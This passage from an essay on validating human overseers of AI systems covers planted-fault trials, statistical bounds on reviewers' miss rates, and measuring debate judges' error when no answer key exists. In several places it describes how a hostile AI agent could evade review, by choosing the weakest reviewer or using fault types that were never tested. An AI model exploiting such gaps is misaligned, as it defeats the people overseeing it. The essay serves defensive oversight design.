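Results can look very different when there is an opponent. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government teams had got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. This isn't directly comparable with the European airport's 88% detection rate for planted images, because the undercover teams tested whole checkpoints, including body searches. The official results are secret. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his testimony to the US Senate as inspector general, Roth (2016) blamed the weaknesses his office had found on a combination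 of technology failures and human error. Planted commands similarly test Mira but not the gate's display, so the company also needs opponents who attack the whole system.

### How many planted faults a bound needs

Suppose Mira catches all of *n* planted faults. If her true miss rate were *p*, and the trials were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

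(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, and the approximation works when *p* is small. To show that her miss rate is below 1%, Mira needs about 300 trials without a miss, and each miss increases the number she needs.

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 |

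The company has to set the number of trials in advance. If it keeps extending the test until the result looks good, the bound no longer holds.

Some guarantees need far more trials. In one worst-case calculation for debate with a sensitivity limit, the judge's error rate had to be below 0.16%, and showing that would take almost 1,900 trials without a miss. If Mira reviews 100 requests a day and two of them are planted, even 300 trials take 150 working days.

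Ten engineers could finish in 15 days, but the result would apply only to their average miss rate. Each would have only 30 trials, enough to show that her own miss rate is below about 10%. If one engineer misses 10% and the others miss nothing, the average is 1%, but an agent that can choose its reviewer can pick the one who misses 10%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommends pooling enough data before judging individual screeners, and using a large set of threats that represents what they are supposed to find.

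The bound covers only faults like the planted ones. Suppose Mira catches every ordinary fault but, as in the earlier example, misses 40% of those with a wildcard. If three of the 300 planted faults have a wildcard, she has a 22% chance (0.6³) of a perfect score. The company would then report a miss rate below 1%, even though a hostile agent would use only faults with wildcards. To get a 1% bound for each of ten types of fault, the company would need about 3,000 trials, and the agent might still invent a type that the company hadn't tested.

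Showing the same faults to more engineers doesn't help much. If a team shows the same 30 faulty commands to each of ten engineers, it has 300 results but has sampled only 30 faults. It could easily have left out a fault that everybody misses.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these tests require known correct answers, which are not available for many of the questions people want judges to answer. For this reason, Wei Dai doubted that experiments could verify ε, the fraction of questions on which Irving's protocol in the UK AISI post lets a debater overrule the judge.

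Planting faults gets around part of this objection. A team can take a sound piece of research, alter one step and know that the step is wrong, even if a judge would need a week to find it. But the team can plant only mistakes it understands, so nobody will plant a flawed method that everyone in the field believes is sound.

Irving's first reply was to compare the judges' answers with those of larger, more expert teams. Because those teams can also be wrong, the comparison gives only a range for the judges' error rate. If judges disagree with experts on a fraction *d* of yes-or-no questions, and the experts are wrong on a fraction *e*, the judges' error rate lies between |*d* − *e*| and *d* + *e*. For example, if they disagree on 8% of questions and the experts are wrong on 3%, the judges are wrong on between 5% and 11%. The upper figure applies when the judges share all of the experts' mistakes.

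Developers can learn a little about the experts' error rate by giving expert teams a day, a week and then a month on the same questions. If the answers keep changing, the earlier ones were unreliable, but stable answers may be either correct or the result of a misconception all the experts share. Irving limited the claim to some cases, and noted that developers also need to know which questions the judges will face, which is hard.

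His second reply was to set ε as high as it can go while the protocol stays useful. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", and it doesn't measure the judges' errors, but it gives developers a maximum error rate to test against. If the protocol remains useful up to an ε of 3.5%, about 86 trials without a miss would support the assumption for questions like those in the test. If judges turn out to be wrong 6% of the time, the developers know that the guarantee fails.

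Neither reply covers questions that are beyond every available expert. The closest test uses questions that experts can answer but the judges can't, like those Recchia and colleagues used on medicine and law. In its research agenda, UK AISI describes the setting as one in which the model knows more about the task than its raters, but the quality of its output is knowable in principle. It also proposes trials in which people look for real vulnerabilities in code they have never seen.

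These tests are more informative if developers vary the gap in knowledge between judges and experts. For example, school leavers, law students and junior lawyers could judge debates about questions that senior lawyers have already settled. If accuracy stays high as the gap widens, developers have some reason to expect the protocol to work when senior lawyers judge an AI system that knows more than they do, but not if accuracy falls with each step. Both conclusions are extrapolations, because an AI system that knows more than any expert may make arguments that no senior lawyer would have thought of.

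### What a guarantee should report about its judges

- Who the judges are, what they know about the subject, and how the company selected, trained and paid them.
- The conditions of the test, including items per hour, time into the shift, what the screen showed, and who controlled the display.
- How common faults were during the test and how common they are in use, counting planted ones.
- Who chose the planted faults, what that opponent knew, and how many faults of each type the judges saw.
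- How often judges looked, and how often those who looked found the fault.
- Misses and false alarms, with the number of trials, the 95% upper bound on misses, and the values of d′ and c.
- The worst result for any type of fault and any judge, as well as the average.
- How often several judges missed the same fault.
- Whether judges could tell planted items from real ones.
- Where the answer key came from, and which questions in actual use have none.
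- The error rate the guarantee can tolerate, next to the measured bound.
- The date of the last test, and which changes to the AI system, the screen or the workload require a new one.
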